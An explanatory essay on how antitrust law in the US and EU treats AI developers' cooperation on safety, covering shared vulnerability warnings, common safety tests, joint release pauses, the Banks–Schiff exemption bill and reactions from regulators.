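In September 2026, Amodei asked developers to agree on limits to their progress, but warned that some of this might be illegal without government support. He was referring to antitrust laws, which are meant to make companies compete. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product looks a lot like the agreements Congress wrote those laws to stop.

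### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), discussing cooperation between AI laboratories, explains that courts strike down only "unreasonable" restraints, because almost every contract restrains trade a little. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

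Section 1 covers only agreements. A company that pauses on its own doesn't violate it, and neither does a competitor that reads about the pause and independently decides to follow.

The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers or competitors can sue for three times what they lost. Each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. If three developers delayed a model together and a court found that this cost customers $500 million, any one of them might have to pay $1.5 billion. But customers would struggle to prove how much they lost by not having the model.

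Safety is a weak defense in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law. A developer can still argue that a joint test makes its products better, but it can't easily argue that competition itself makes AI dangerous, which is the main reason for wanting developers to slow down together.

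### Three agreements and their risks

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a rival about a vulnerability | Rule of reason, very probably lawful | The warning reveals release plans |
| Adopt a common safety test | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Members design the test so that outsiders fail |
| Delay a release or cap training together | Possibly condemned outright | The safety benefit may not count |

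In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC set a good precedent for sharing vulnerabilities when they stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical details, such as the signature of an attack, but not output or strategic plans. A description of a jailbreak would fit, but a warning that reveals the date of the next release might not.

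Companies in many industries set common standards, but some have used safety standards against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face suspicion of using safety standards this way if a rival's model failed their planned standards body's tests.

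An agreement to delay a release or cap training is the riskiest of the three, because a court could treat it as a limit on output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the federal government accused them of using joint research on pollution controls to delay installing the devices. Unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, which delayed a cleaner product, an AI pause would delay a more dangerous one, but after the engineers' case developers would find it hard to use that difference as a defense.

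A law on cooperative research requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and it reduces the damages companies can owe if they notify the government of the project. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. A promise to stop research is hard to present as joint research.

EU law differs mainly in allowing a defense that American courts don't consider when they condemn an agreement outright. The EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But even a serious restriction can be lawful if the companies prove that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further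 than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition.

### From early research to a request for a waiver

In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield published *AI & Antitrust*, an early study of the problem. They examined forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI developers and argued that careful design could reduce the conflict with competition law. OpenAI's assist clause is one of the harder cases. OpenAI may leave a market on its own, but if it signed an agreement with a rival to stop competing, a court might treat that as an agreement to divide up the market.

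When Hua and Belfield wrote, companies could still consult official guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The comment period closed in May, but the agencies don't seem to have issued new ones by early December.

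Frontier developers probably lost less than smaller companies did. In the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members together held at most 20% of the market, and the leading developers would hold far more. A separate rule for research collaborations might have helped them if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Neither promise covered agreements that courts condemn outright. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a 25% threshold for research in its comments to the agencies, but that would still be too low to cover the market leaders.

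*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that Anthropic had already asked for clarity about whether developers could work together on safety standards. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei went further in September 2026 and asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on their pace. The waiver, which commentators often call narrow, has a narrow purpose but would permit the kind of agreement that antitrust law treats most harshly.

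OpenAI acted as though it needed no antitrust exemption for ordinary safety work. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, likened OpenAI's collaboration with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to airlines helping each other with safety. His remarks, reported in Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, did not address whether the companies could lawfully agree to slow down.

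Officials from both parties were skeptical. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies would use the combination to keep others out. Lina Khan, FTC chair under Biden, wrote that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument offers reassurance about sharing warnings and tests, but Amodei was asking about joint limits on development, which Kanter did not endorse.

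Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, was more inviting. On 17 September he said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", that none had asked for one, and that the government might update its guidance on cyber threats to cover AI. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. But they were seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, not asking whether a specific plan was legal.

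Rivals that want to agree on safety can already describe their plan to the Justice Department, which replies in a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge them. The process can take only days, as it did in April 2020 when the department cleared a plan by medical suppliers to distribute protective equipment together. A letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though a court may find it persuasive.

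There is no public record of a frontier developer requesting such a letter for a safety agreement, or of an American authority refusing to clear such an agreement or taking a developer to court over one.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One objected that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that the engineers' case may bar them from doing so. The group was small, anonymous and chosen by a business association, but its members had no obvious reason to make cooperation harder than necessary.

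### The Banks–Schiff proposal

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. The bill itself, U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), contains two exemptions:

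- Companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with a listed security risk. Assistance includes staff and hardware, so one developer could lend another engineers to contain a runaway model.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk. They would first have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

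The listed risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these substantially more likely. The second exemption could therefore cover much of what Amodei and Pachocki proposed, though the sponsors' press release doesn't mention agreements to delay releases or limit training.

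The companies would not need the department's approval, and the public would not see their notice. But if someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. A company that also wanted to protect its lead might fail this test. A plaintiff could quote Amodei's argument that coordinated pacing preserves commercial advantage. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase security risks overall.

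According to the press release, the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. But in the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to the exemption for sharing information and assistance. For agreements to delay or limit AI, the main protection against abuse is the requirement that they serve only security.

Supporters first tried to attach the idea to the annual defense bill. Representative Bob Latta offered a version in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It would have required notice to the FTC as well, and either agency could have ended the protection by deciding that the companies were behaving unreasonably. That would give developers little certainty while Ferguson runs the FTC. Schiff and Banks submitted their own amendment on 13 July (U.S. Senate, *SA 6561*). The Senate ordered it to "lie on the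 table", which left it available for a later vote.

It is unclear how far the amendment got. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but the word "sought" in the headline suggests that they didn't keep it. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common version of the bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

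The exemption had not become law by the start of December. Latta's separate House bill had gone to the Judiciary Committee in July, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action by late August. If Congress does not pass the exemption, in a separate bill or as part of a defense bill, before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again under a Democratic majority.

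### Deterrent, excuse or barrier to competitors

Developers have good reason to fear antitrust liability for a joint pause. No court has ruled on one, and the most likely plaintiffs are already in court. xAI, which the three companies left out of their planned standards body, is suing OpenAI under antitrust law over other matters. Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect the companies, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval by officials gives no immunity.

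Even a public offer to slow down carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of inviting its competitor to collude. On a call with investors, Valassis had offered to end a price war if the competitor did the same. A developer that publicly promises to stop if its rivals stop makes the same kind of offer, though nobody has accused Amodei or Altman of breaking the law this way.

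The opposing view is that antitrust law has become an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the Banks–Schiff bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. In October, Schiff himself blamed the failure of voluntary safeguards on "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", not on antitrust law (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

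Others fear that cooperation on safety will shut out competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. AI Central argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. AI Central overstates how much this happens now, since each developer still chooses its own thresholds, but a shared standards body would create that danger.

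Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to an unreleased model to find software flaws, drew a similar objection. An April article in ProMarket, which AI Central summarizes, argued that the arrangement could violate section 1 because only members got the model. It added that AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting access. The legal claim looks weak unless the partners agreed to keep others out, because a company acting alone can usually choose its customers. The worry about commercial disadvantage is more reasonable, since a software maker without access had to find its flaws with weaker tools than its competitors.

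Antitrust law explains very little of why developers haven't cooperated more on warnings and tests. They have exchanged jailbreaks and tested each other's models without an antitrust exemption, and no authority is known to have objected. The law is a more serious obstacle to a joint pause, and it probably explains why companies that say they want one haven't signed anything.

But antitrust law doesn't explain why no developer visibly held back when a rival paused, since holding back without an agreement would have been legal. Competitors may also lawfully lobby together for a binding limit on all of them. Commercial pressure therefore better explains most of the developers' inaction. A developer that believes antitrust law is the main obstacle could send the Justice Department a specific plan, such as a three-month cap on training that ends once an agreed monitoring test is passed. If the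 department rejected the plan, that would be the first direct evidence that the law prevents such cooperation.
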